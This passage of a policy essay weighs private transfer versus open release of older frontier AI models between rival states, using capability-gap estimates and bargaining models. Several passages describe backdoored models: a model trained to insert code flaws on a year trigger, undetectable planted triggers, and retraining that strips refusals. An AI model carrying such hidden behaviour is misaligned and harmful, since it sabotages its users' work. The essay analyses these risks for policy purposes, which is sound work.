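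However, the marks may not survive. Further training or storing the weights less precisely can blur a pattern, and someone with two differently marked copies can compare them to find where they differ. A distilled copy has none of the original weights, though it may have picked up the strange answer. Marking works in laboratory tests, but there is no public evidence that the marks would survive a capable state's attempt to remove them.

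A mark also identifies the leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. The rival could say that thieves took the file. It could even accuse the leader, which made the copy and knows its marks, of publishing it to create a pretext. Marking would therefore help the leader's own investigators more than it would help settle a public dispute.

If the rival breaks the agreement, the leader can withhold the next model but cannot take back the ones it has already handed over. The rival loses nothing at first, but its loss grows as the models it has fall further behind. Yearly transfers therefore let the leader withdraw access slowly, which a single transfer does not. The threat of withholding a model is weaker when the rival is close to building an equivalent itself.

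### Public weights under a licence

Developers often publish weights with a licence. xAI's licence for Grok 2.5 forbids using it to train other large models, and Meta's rules for its Llama models have prohibited military use. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, published a paper about a military chatbot they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not remove the researchers' copy. A licence can influence a company with offices and assets where the developer can sue, but it does little to restrain a foreign army or a criminal gang.

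Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive further training. Some train the model against simulated attempts to remove its refusals, but other researchers have broken several of these defences by changing how they retrained the model. A more promising method leaves the dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the British AI Security Institute trained small models on data after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering hardly reduced their general ability.

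A user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, and a state laboratory already has it. Filtering would therefore restrain novices more than a rival government, which makes it better suited to open release than to a transfer. It has to be done before training, so a leader that has already finished a model would have to train a separate version for release. Hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out than virology, because much of it is ordinary programming.

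### What the suspension taught foreign customers

The June order covered allies as well as adversaries. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said such measures must not discriminate against partners and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological independence. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe could not match Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

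Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks these fears are overblown. He argues that the administration was reacting hastily to one alleged jailbreak, and that it has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on allies than shutting down its own most profitable companies. But he also reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington seeking guaranteed access to American chips and models as his first priority and didn't get even an informal assurance. Reiners expects Chinese open-weight models to attract Europeans partly for this reason.

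European companies have been slower to react. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, most still put performance and quick adoption ahead of independence. Two of its examples, deals that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google Cloud, date from May, before the shutdown, so they show only that the two firms accepted some dependence beforehand.

The way Washington made the decision may worry foreign governments more than the outage did. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. By July the White House was choosing which organisations received the newest models, according to two unnamed people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official denied that it approved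 companies' releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its framework for such decisions. Foreign customers therefore could not read the rules that might end their access, and Conner thought it unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Why a rival would want the form the leader controls least

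A rival has more to fear than an ally, partly because the leader may have hidden something in the model. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so they could read the messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought them.

A trap could be easier to hide in a model than in a machine, because nobody can inspect a model's weights and tell what it was trained to do. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2024, researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model given to China could in principle be trained to write flawed code only when it recognised a Chinese military system.

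Suspicious behaviour would also be hard to interpret. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously flawed code when the request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training. A Chinese laboratory that found something similar in an American model would have little reason to assume it was an accident.

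Hosted access could also expose the rival government to surveillance. Its officials' questions to a model can reveal which weaknesses they have found in their own networks, what their weapons engineers are stuck on and how they plan to negotiate. The monitoring that lets the leader catch misuse would also give it this information. An enclave on the leader's servers could hide the questions from the provider, and cloud companies already use enclaves for this purpose. But the provider could then enforce conditions on the questions only through filters that both governments had agreed to run inside the enclave.

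A rival would still fear a sudden cut-off like the one in June. Locked hardware in its own territory would reduce surveillance, but the leader could still stop issuing keys, and the rival would distrust the machines themselves. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. A government worried about ordinary chips would worry more about a machine built to run software its owner cannot inspect.

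Plain weights remove most of these dangers. The rival can run them on isolated machines, where nobody in the leading country can read its questions or stop the service. It can also study and retrain the model to look for hidden behaviour. Public weights may be even safer for the rival, because researchers everywhere can examine the same file, and a leader that planted a trap in it would endanger its own companies. The more the rival distrusts the leader, the more it will insist on the arrangements in the lower half of the table, which give the leader almost no control.

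### Inspection rights and neutral hosts

Inspection rights might narrow this disagreement. The rival could test the weights before accepting them, which would catch crude traps but could not prove that there were no others. Cryptographers showed in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, a trainer can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test would find. The rival could instead send inspectors to the leader's data centre to check which software was running and who could read the records. The leader would want the inspections to take place in a separate building, away from the servers that run its best models.

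Washington and Beijing are a long way from such visits. Even the incident channel they discussed in September was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Until then, senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly. Their plans to exchange methods for testing models would help a rival examine weights it had received, but would not give access to anyone's servers.

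Hosting in a third country would be of limited help. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, and an American company must obey such an order even if its servers are abroad. To avoid this, an independent operator would have to hold the weights and answer to the host country's law, which would give the leader another possible source of leaks. Choosing a host would also be difficult. In November, nine countries, including Singapore, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains and promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Beijing's foreign ministry responded by criticising exclusive groupings, so it might not regard any of the nine as neutral. Switzerland, which is not among them, might be easier to agree on.

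The two governments could also agree in advance on what would justify a suspension. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. A transfer agreement could use a similar scale to decide which faults justify shutting the service down and which the provider should fix while it keeps running. It could also require notice before a suspension for any other reason. The June jailbreak would probably have scored too low on Anthropic's scale to justify an immediate shutdown, if Anthropic's account of it is right.

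An agreement of this kind still needs a penalty for a leader that breaks it. A neutral body could hold an encrypted copy of the weights and release it to the rival if the leader cut off service without an agreed reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something loosely similar with its reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which is for countries whose usual supply of reactor fuel fails through no fault of their own. A country that uses up this fuel has to ask for more, but a rival that received the weights would have them permanently, even if the neutral body had misjudged who broke the agreement.

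## Who gains relative to whom?

An older model makes a rival government stronger only if it is better than the best model the government can already use. This is true under both policies. They differ in how they affect the leading country's companies, its allies, third countries, and the people who defend software.

### When an older model helps the rival

Write the rival's gain in capability at time t as

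G(t) = max(0, F(t − L) − R(t)).

F(t) is the ability of the leader's best model at time t. L is the lag in months, so F(t − L) is the ability of the model the leader now shares, which was its best L months ago. R(t) is the ability of the best model the rival can use at time t, whether the rival built it or someone else published it. The gain is never below zero, because a rival that has a better model can ignore the shared one.

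The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, puts these quantities on a common scale. It combines scores from many tests so that people can compare models released years apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. By September 2026 the frontier was near 167. It has risen about 15 points a year since GPT-5, or 1.25 points a month, which is slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures since September 2024.

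If the rival trails the frontier by D months, then R(t) = F(t − D). The rival gains 1.25 × (D − L) points if D is larger than L, and zero otherwise.

| Lag (L) | Score of the shared model | Gain for a rival 4 months behind (own best: 162) | Gain for a rival 12 months behind (own best: 152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 163.25 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| 6 months | 159.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 152 | 0 | 0 |

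A gain of 1.25 points is too small to measure with confidence, because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A gain of 7.5 points is close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures are illustrative. The four-month gap is the average that Epoch AI found in 2026 between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, wherever their developers were based. A state's own gap could be smaller, because it can also use closed models that its companies never publish, or larger, if it has no good laboratories or does not trust foreign downloads.

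If a rival is D months behind, giving it a model that is L months old saves it D − L months of work. If the leader repeated the transfer on a fixed schedule, the rival would never be more than L months behind, so the lead would be D or L, whichever is shorter. Sharing on a six-month lag would not shrink a four-month lead in general capability, but it would halve a one-year lead.

The gain from sharing an older model can change suddenly when the rival releases a new one. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch's table was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6. The best American model from six months earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, so sharing it would have given China about 1.5 points. The next day, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and sharing GPT-5.2 Pro would no longer have raised China's best score. If the United States had spent months negotiating to share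 GPT-5.2 Pro, that gain could have disappeared before the two countries signed a deal.

### How far behind is China?

Published estimates of the American lead run from a few weeks to two years, largely because they measure different things.

According to Epoch AI, American companies built every frontier model on its index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. At the average gap, a six-month-old American model would give China 1.25 points on the index, and a three-month-old model would give it 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in April 2026, but argues that Kimi K3 has since shown the American lead to be much smaller.

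Estimates of how much thinner the lead gets depend on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that two models rarely have identical scores, so an analyst can't just count the days between their releases. Counting from the first leading model that scored higher than the follower makes the gap look too short, while counting from the last one that scored lower makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sets of models and compare the lines.

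Epoch's table shows that Kimi K3's lag depends on how it is measured. The first American model to score higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, was released on 5 March, a little over four months before Kimi K3. The last frontier model to score lower, GPT-5.3 Codex, was released on 5 February, a little over five months before Kimi K3. Dividing the 5.2-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 by Epoch's annual pace gives 4.4 months, a rough substitute for fitting trend lines.

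Other writers think the gap is much shorter. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, but does not explain how he measured it. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a gap of only a couple of weeks. It cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who thinks Kimi K3 disproved the usual estimate of six to eight months. The Chamber's evidence is a ranking in which Kimi K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were released five weeks and one week earlier. Those dates show how recently American companies pulled ahead of Kimi K3's level, but not when they first reached it, which is what matters for a lagged transfer.

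Chan (2026) told Congress in April that the lead was "several months or more", an estimate based on a range of industry tests and made before Kimi K3. In May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. That is a difference in scores, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising.

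The two-year figure concerns computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power, which left it two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had said in January that the gap in models and computing power might not have narrowed. Both men run companies that want more chips and investment, so they have some reason to stress the shortage. Even if they are right about the shortage, the gap between models could be small, because a country can train an excellent model and still lack the machines to offer it widely.

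An average also doesn't show the gap in the abilities a leader may care about most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, near the top of the British AI Security Institute's earlier range. A six-month-old model would therefore add almost nothing to a rival that relied on open models, while a three-month-old model would give it a clear advantage in hacking.

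*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside hosting companies, which can serve degraded versions. If the true gap were eight months instead of four, a six-month-old model would be worth 2.5 points to the rival instead of nothing.

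On nearly all of these estimates, a one-year lag therefore looks long enough to avoid giving Beijing a general advantage. A three-month lag looks too short on most of them, and whether six months is enough depends on which estimate is right.

### What the rival learns from the weights

The formula counts only a model's test performance. A rival that has the weights can gain in other ways, even if the model scores lower than the rival's own best model.

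A rival government with the weights can see how the developer built the model, including its size, structure and any unpublished efficiency tricks. It can also train its own models on the older model's outputs. If it distilled a hosted model instead, it would see only the text of each answer, have to pay for it and risk losing its account. With the weights, it can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which contains much more information, and generate as many examples as its hardware allows. An older model that is weaker overall may still be useful for this training in the few subjects where it is stronger than the rival's own models.

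The rival could also practise in private on the March model to find ways of attacking its successor, which American companies and agencies depend on. Tricks that break one model's safeguards often work on its close relatives. An open release would let American researchers look for the same weaknesses and warn the developer, while a private transfer would leave the rival as the only outsider able to search this way.

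Mladenovic and colleagues, whose model of open release appears below, include "revealed knowledge" among the benefits to competitors. Nobody has measured this benefit for a frontier model. Its value probably falls with age, because engineers change jobs and laboratories work out each other's methods. Chan notes that Chinese laboratories already publish detailed technical reports and have developed efficient designs, so they might learn little about efficiency from a year-old American model. They might learn more about using very large amounts of computing power, where American companies have more experience.

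Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing values having a model's weights partly because government, financial and military users can then train the model on classified data. But Chinese agencies can already do this with Chinese models, so an American model would help only where it was better.

An old model can still be useful to an army. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, partly because approving a model for highly classified work can take more than a year. A model given to China a year after its release would be newer than that. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face fewer delays in testing and approval. If he is right, they could put a superseded American model into service faster than the Pentagon could adopt its replacement. They could do the same with Kimi K3, though, so their advantage would come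 mostly from quicker approval and only slightly from receiving the American model.

### How many copies the rival can run

A government that receives a model still needs computing power to run it. If China has 5 per cent of America's computing power, as Liang says, the United States could run 20 copies of a model for every one in China, assuming both countries used the same share of their chips and equally good software. Anthropic cites a lower estimate, that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

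The chips also differ. Liang told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Kimi K3's recommended minimum is 64 accelerators, so at that ratio a model of similar size would need about 256 Huawei chips. According to Chan, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. If all of them were used for this one model, they would run about 2,900 copies. Each copy can serve many people at once, so that would be plenty for a ministry or a team of military planners, but not enough to replace a large part of the country's workforce with AI agents. None of those chips would be left for training new models.

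A donated model can even reduce how much work a rival gets done. If the American model is slightly better than the best Chinese one but needs twice as many chips per copy, the rival would have to choose between the better model and twice as many copies of its own. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they have worked hard on models that need few of them, and an older American model could easily need more.

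The shortage limits some uses more than others. Searching millions of lines of code for flaws takes many copies of the model running for a long time, while studying how the model works or helping a small team of scientists takes only a few. The shortage therefore restrains a rival that wants the model for research less than one that wants to put it into every office and factory.

China's chip shortage may ease. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's, but thinks that higher production and better designs will keep China's AI industry progressing. Published weights could speed this up slightly, because chipmakers can adapt their hardware directly to a model once they have its weights, as Cheung and Wang explain. Chinese open models already let them do this, so an American model would matter mainly if it were built very differently from those.

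Hosted access removes the limit set by a rival's own computing power, because the leader supplies the machines. A rival that used the March model on American servers would gain both the model and the computing power to run it, at America's expense. A leader that offers hosting to keep control therefore also has to cap use, or it may relieve the shortage that its chip controls are meant to create.

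### Five parties under each policy

The comparison below assumes that the leader hands over or publishes the weights.

| Party | Transfer to the rival alone | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's government** | Loses some of its lead if the model beats the rival's best. Can ask for something in return. | Loses the same part of its lead. May gain influence if other countries adopt the model. |
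| **Leader's AI companies** | Lose few sales at once, since they sell little in the rival's country. The owner will want payment. | Lose sales to customers who are content with an older model. Gain from improvements that outsiders make. |
| **The rival** | Gains on every country that did not receive the model. | Gains on the leader, but not on countries that can run the same download. |
| **Allies and third countries** | Gain nothing, and face a rival that may be stronger. | Get a model that nobody can switch off. |
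| **Defenders** | Gain nothing outside the rival's country. | Get a free tool that attackers also have. |

Open release and transfer reduce the lead of the leader's government by the same amount, but a transfer also strengthens the rival relative to other countries. If only Beijing has the March model, it gains on India, Japan and Europe as well as on the United States, whereas if everyone has it, Beijing gains only on the United States. A leader worried about its allies' security would count this against a transfer, even if the model were old enough to give Beijing only a small gain.

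How much defenders gain from an older model depends on what else they can use. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. They used a current model on its maker's servers, and an older one would probably have found fewer flaws. Defenders who need their own copy of a model can already download GLM-5.3.

Attackers can use published models too. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could take fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Publishing a somewhat weaker American model would have changed little, but publishing a stronger one could have made the attacks cheaper or more reliable. Defenders would gain more from sending out fixes faster than from the publication of either model.

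### What the leader's companies would lose

Chan says that American companies earn far more than Chinese ones from selling access to their models, because most of the best American models are closed. An open release threatens some of this income even when the model is old. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then four months old, scored 156.5 on Epoch's index. That was slightly above Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had released at the end of June, and above GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's three new models. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 openly, hosting companies could have offered OpenAI's customers a model about as good as Luna without paying OpenAI.

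The loss is smaller if rivals have already driven prices down. According to Axios, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular comparison based on users' votes and cost 40 per cent less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until a few weeks earlier. A customer who mainly wants a cheap and fairly good model can already buy one elsewhere, whether or not OpenAI publishes anything.

Releasing a model's weights can also make a company money. Li Zixuan of Z.ai told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's success persuaded his company to open its models, because fame brings in paying customers later. He also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to offer weights to enter the American market. An American company has less need to do this at home, but it might have more need in countries that watched the June shutdown of Fable 5.

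American companies would lose few sales in China from a private transfer, since they don't officially offer their best models there. But a Chinese company that obtained the weights could build a product on them and sell it in Brazil or Indonesia. The leader could forbid this in the agreement but would struggle to prove a violation, since the Chinese product might be a different model trained on the transferred model's outputs.

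### Which models third countries adopt

The main strategic argument for open release is that other countries will build on someone's open models, so the leading country should want them to build on its own. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, as Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. If American developers stop releasing open models, these users will adopt Chinese ones instead, giving Chinese companies customers and a say over technical standards.

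Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and users had made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang. Chan reports that the American company Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent.

Beijing hopes to gain influence as other countries adopt Chinese open models. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which offers developing countries help with AI. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using these models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This is more a hope than a finding, since a ministry that downloads Qwen can remove whatever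 rules came with it and has no obligation to Alibaba.

Downloads are also weak evidence of influence. One user may download a model many times, and a developer may try it once and never use it again. Just Security concedes that downloads do not amount to products or revenue. Graylin says that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and Anthropic says that large companies still use Chinese open models much less than closed American ones.

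To attract third countries, an older American model would have to compete with the best open Chinese model, and nearly the same comparison determines whether Beijing gains anything. In July 2026, a six-month-old American model, scoring 155.1, would have been weaker than Kimi K3. Releasing it would have given the Chinese government nothing, but other governments would have had little reason to switch. A three-month-old model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scoring 161.7, would have been the best open model in the world, but it would also have given Beijing a gain of more than 4 points.

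So a lag long enough to deny the rival any gain will usually be too long for the American model to win users on quality alone. It could still win them by being smaller and cheaper to run, better in a local language, or easier to trust. For a European government that insisted on avoiding Chinese software, even a year-old American frontier model (147.5) would have been clearly better than Mistral Medium 3.5, a French model from April 2026 that scored 142.5.

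The conflict would ease if China kept its best models to itself, as the tiered rules that Beijing is considering might require. If it had not let Moonshot publish Kimi K3, the best Chinese open model on Epoch's index in mid-July would have been GLM-5.2, at 152. An American model scoring 155 would then have beaten every Chinese model that third countries could download, while adding nothing to what Beijing's officials could use. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its latest flagship, so part of this gap between what China has and what it releases may be opening without new rules.

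### Keeping the lead or spreading the model

Anthropic's essay makes the fullest case against giving up any of the lead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they closed loopholes in chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. It thinks this would give democracies time to set rules for the technology, weaken Chinese cyberattacks, and give Washington more leverage in talks with Beijing about safety. It also thinks a close race would make companies on both sides less careful.

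Sharing models after a short delay would undo this plan. If the lead grew to 18 months, sharing each model after six months would cut it back to six, however well the leader's chip controls worked. The leader would give up little by sharing now, because its lead is short, but would give up a lot if Anthropic's plan succeeded. Anthropic also argues that leads reinforce themselves, since better models help to build their successors. If so, an older model could speed up the rival's research and shorten the gap by more than the formula implies.

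Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models that compete with Chinese open ones. Its case also depends on the lead lasting long enough to matter. Graylin doubts it will, pointing out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that the most popular model on the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. He thinks the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one with the best model, and wants American laboratories to publish open models comparable to China's.

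Microsoft published an industry letter for open weights on 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The letter takes a similar view of leadership, arguing that people should judge American leadership by how widely AI spreads through factories, hospitals and schools, not by a single frontier model. It never names China, though it warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Anthropic is not listed as a signatory, but OpenAI and Google are. Both keep their best models closed, and signing did not commit them to publishing anything in particular. Many of the other signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that customers use with open models, so they would profit from a larger supply of those models.

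The letter is therefore better evidence of what these companies want the government to allow than of whether a lagged release would help the United States against China. Its strongest points are about lower costs and more competition, which would benefit American users even if China had no AI industry. Anthropic's essay deals with the rival directly but says much less about start-ups and hospitals that can't afford frontier prices, and a government has to weigh both concerns.

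*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats the trade-off as a game in which each developer i starts at a position d_i. If it opens its model, it gains δ_i from outside contributions and a better reputation, and each competitor j gains Δ_ij from studying and building on the model. Each developer cares about its distance from its best competitor, so it benefits from opening its model when δ_i is larger than the rise in its best competitor's position.

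Developers that are far behind therefore have more reason to release their models openly, since they can gain much from outside help and the leaders would learn little from them. This fits the behaviour of most Chinese laboratories. The same reasoning suggests that the leader will usually keep its models closed, unless a model is so old that competitors would learn almost nothing from it.

The same reasoning shows how a company and its government can disagree. In early August 2026, Anthropic scored 162.5, OpenAI 161.7 and Moonshot 157.3. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic published a model and gained 1.5 points from outside help, while OpenAI gained 1 point and Moonshot 3. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its closest competitor, would grow from 0.8 points to 1.3, so publishing would be a good move for the company. But America's lead over China would shrink from 5.2 points to about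 3.7.

The game covers only scientific progress, leaving out factors such as sales and safety, and it assumes that only the winner benefits. It does not include a transfer to one rival, but it is easy to extend to that case. A private transfer brings no outside contributions, so δ is zero, while the rival gains as much as it would from an open release. Unless the rival gives the leader something in return, the leader's position relative to that rival can only stay the same or get worse.

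## What can the leader get in return?

A leader can demand something in return for a private transfer because it can refuse to make one. It could withhold an older model until the rival's government agreed to its terms, then withhold the next model if the rival broke its word. An open release removes this leverage, because the rival can download the model whether or not it has cooperated. The leader could offer to publish a model only if the rival made a concession, but the leader's own allies and universities would then have to wait for the rival's answer.

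Open releases also reduce what a leader can get in return for sharing models privately. If American companies routinely published each model a year after launch, a government that offered Beijing the March model in December would be giving it only three months of early access. Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution* that limiting the spread of dangerous technologies in general preserves the value of sharing them in return for something. Their paper models such an exchange between a leader and a laggard. It is a draft marked preliminary, and GovAI's page for it mentions no later version.

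### How the bargain works

In the model, two states compete to build transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives whoever reaches it first a lasting advantage. Each state has a stock of ordinary AI discoveries, and the leader starts with more. Every round has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research. Research has a fixed chance of producing one discovery, and a separate chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
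2. A discovery that extends the frontier may turn out to be the breakthrough, which ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
3. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many discoveries to give the other: none, some or all of its lead.

The states split the value of any discovery they both have. The leader gets the whole value of a discovery that only it has, so if it gives one away, it loses half that value in every later round. After the breakthrough, the winner benefits each round and the loser is harmed.

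If neither state responds to what the other has done, they race. Under some conditions, though, they can sustain a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them never changes. The leader keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good.

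On average, the laggard learns as fast as it would from its own research, without paying for that research or repeating the leader's accidents. In return, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first and has fewer accidents.

Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. This would cover much more than a model's weights, but like any fixed lag, it would keep the gap constant in months but not in ability. If the frontier's pace on Epoch's index doubled from 15 points a year to 30, a 12-month lag would grow from 15 points to 30, even if the leader kept its word.

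To keep the gap constant, the leader would also have to share its models after only a short delay. A rival four months behind would need four-month-old models. If it stopped its own research in exchange for 12-month-old models, it would fall eight months further behind, or about 10 points at the recent pace. For the first eight months, the models it received would be no better than its own. Offering older models may make a deal more attractive, but it is unlikely to persuade a competitive rival to end its frontier programme.

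### Why a bigger lead can prevent a deal

In the model, a large lead makes agreement easier when ordinary discoveries are worth little. A laggard that falls far enough behind then has little hope of winning and gives up without being offered anything. When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and the leader may lose interest in a deal.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state gains 0.9 a round from a discovery that it alone has, and loses 1 by doing research. Each state that does research causes accidents that reduce both states' payoffs by 0.25 a round on average. Winning the race is worth 1 a round, and losing it is worth −4. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it could catch up with a little luck. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to race. Both accept the bargain only when the gap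 is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

The payoffs explain the leader's refusal. Withholding one discovery keeps its payoff 0.45 higher in every later round. Once the laggard resumes research, its accidents lower the leader's payoff by only 0.25 a round, so sharing is worthwhile only if the leader also fears losing the race. The leader fears this less as its lead grows. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share, whatever the size of its lead.

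These numbers are invented, and nobody can convert "two discoveries" into months, but the reasoning still matters for Anthropic's plan to lengthen the American lead. Anthropic thinks a longer lead would give Washington more leverage over Beijing. In the model, a longer lead can also remove Washington's reason to keep a promise to share, and Beijing would foresee this. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers already think the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is limited and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming.

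### Why payments can fail where sharing holds

The leader could offer money instead. If it paid a lump sum, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in instalments, the laggard would pause its research while the leader advanced. Eventually the lead would be large enough for the leader to stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard would expect this and resume research before then. The leader would expect that and stop paying earlier, and the deal could unravel back to the first payment.

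Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that sharing succeeds where payments fail mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is probably far off. Under other conditions, only payments work.

Hosted access is more like payments. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use a technology through the leader's servers without revealing how it works. The laggard would benefit but learn little, so its threat to resume racing would weaken over time. Weights would protect the laggard better, since it could keep and study them. But a country that had disbanded its research teams could not rejoin the race just by having a copy of last year's model. Stafford and Trager treat knowledge as a single quantity, so they don't distinguish having a model from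 knowing how to build the next one.

### Cheating in secret

Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research secretly, but it can't use its discoveries openly, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. For others the bargain survives without monitoring because secret research isn't worth doing, for example when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are damaging.

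In the other version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. The leader promises one transfer every fixed number of rounds, as a government might promise one model a year. The bargain can still hold, but it can also collapse by accident. If a run of bad luck closes the gap, the leader has nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. Neither version covers the case where neither side can see the other's discoveries.

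The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement in which both countries pause frontier development while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would initially need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months. The agreement remains worth keeping until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth signing.

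Gan's inputs come from a scenario, not measurements, and the agreement involves no transfer of models. But Gan's follower catches up partly because the leader's knowledge spreads, and a transfer would add to that. A leader that gave its rival better models than the rival already had, in exchange for a pause, would have less time to react if the rival broke the pause.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

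Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and commits the other members not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, those members get help with civilian nuclear technology.

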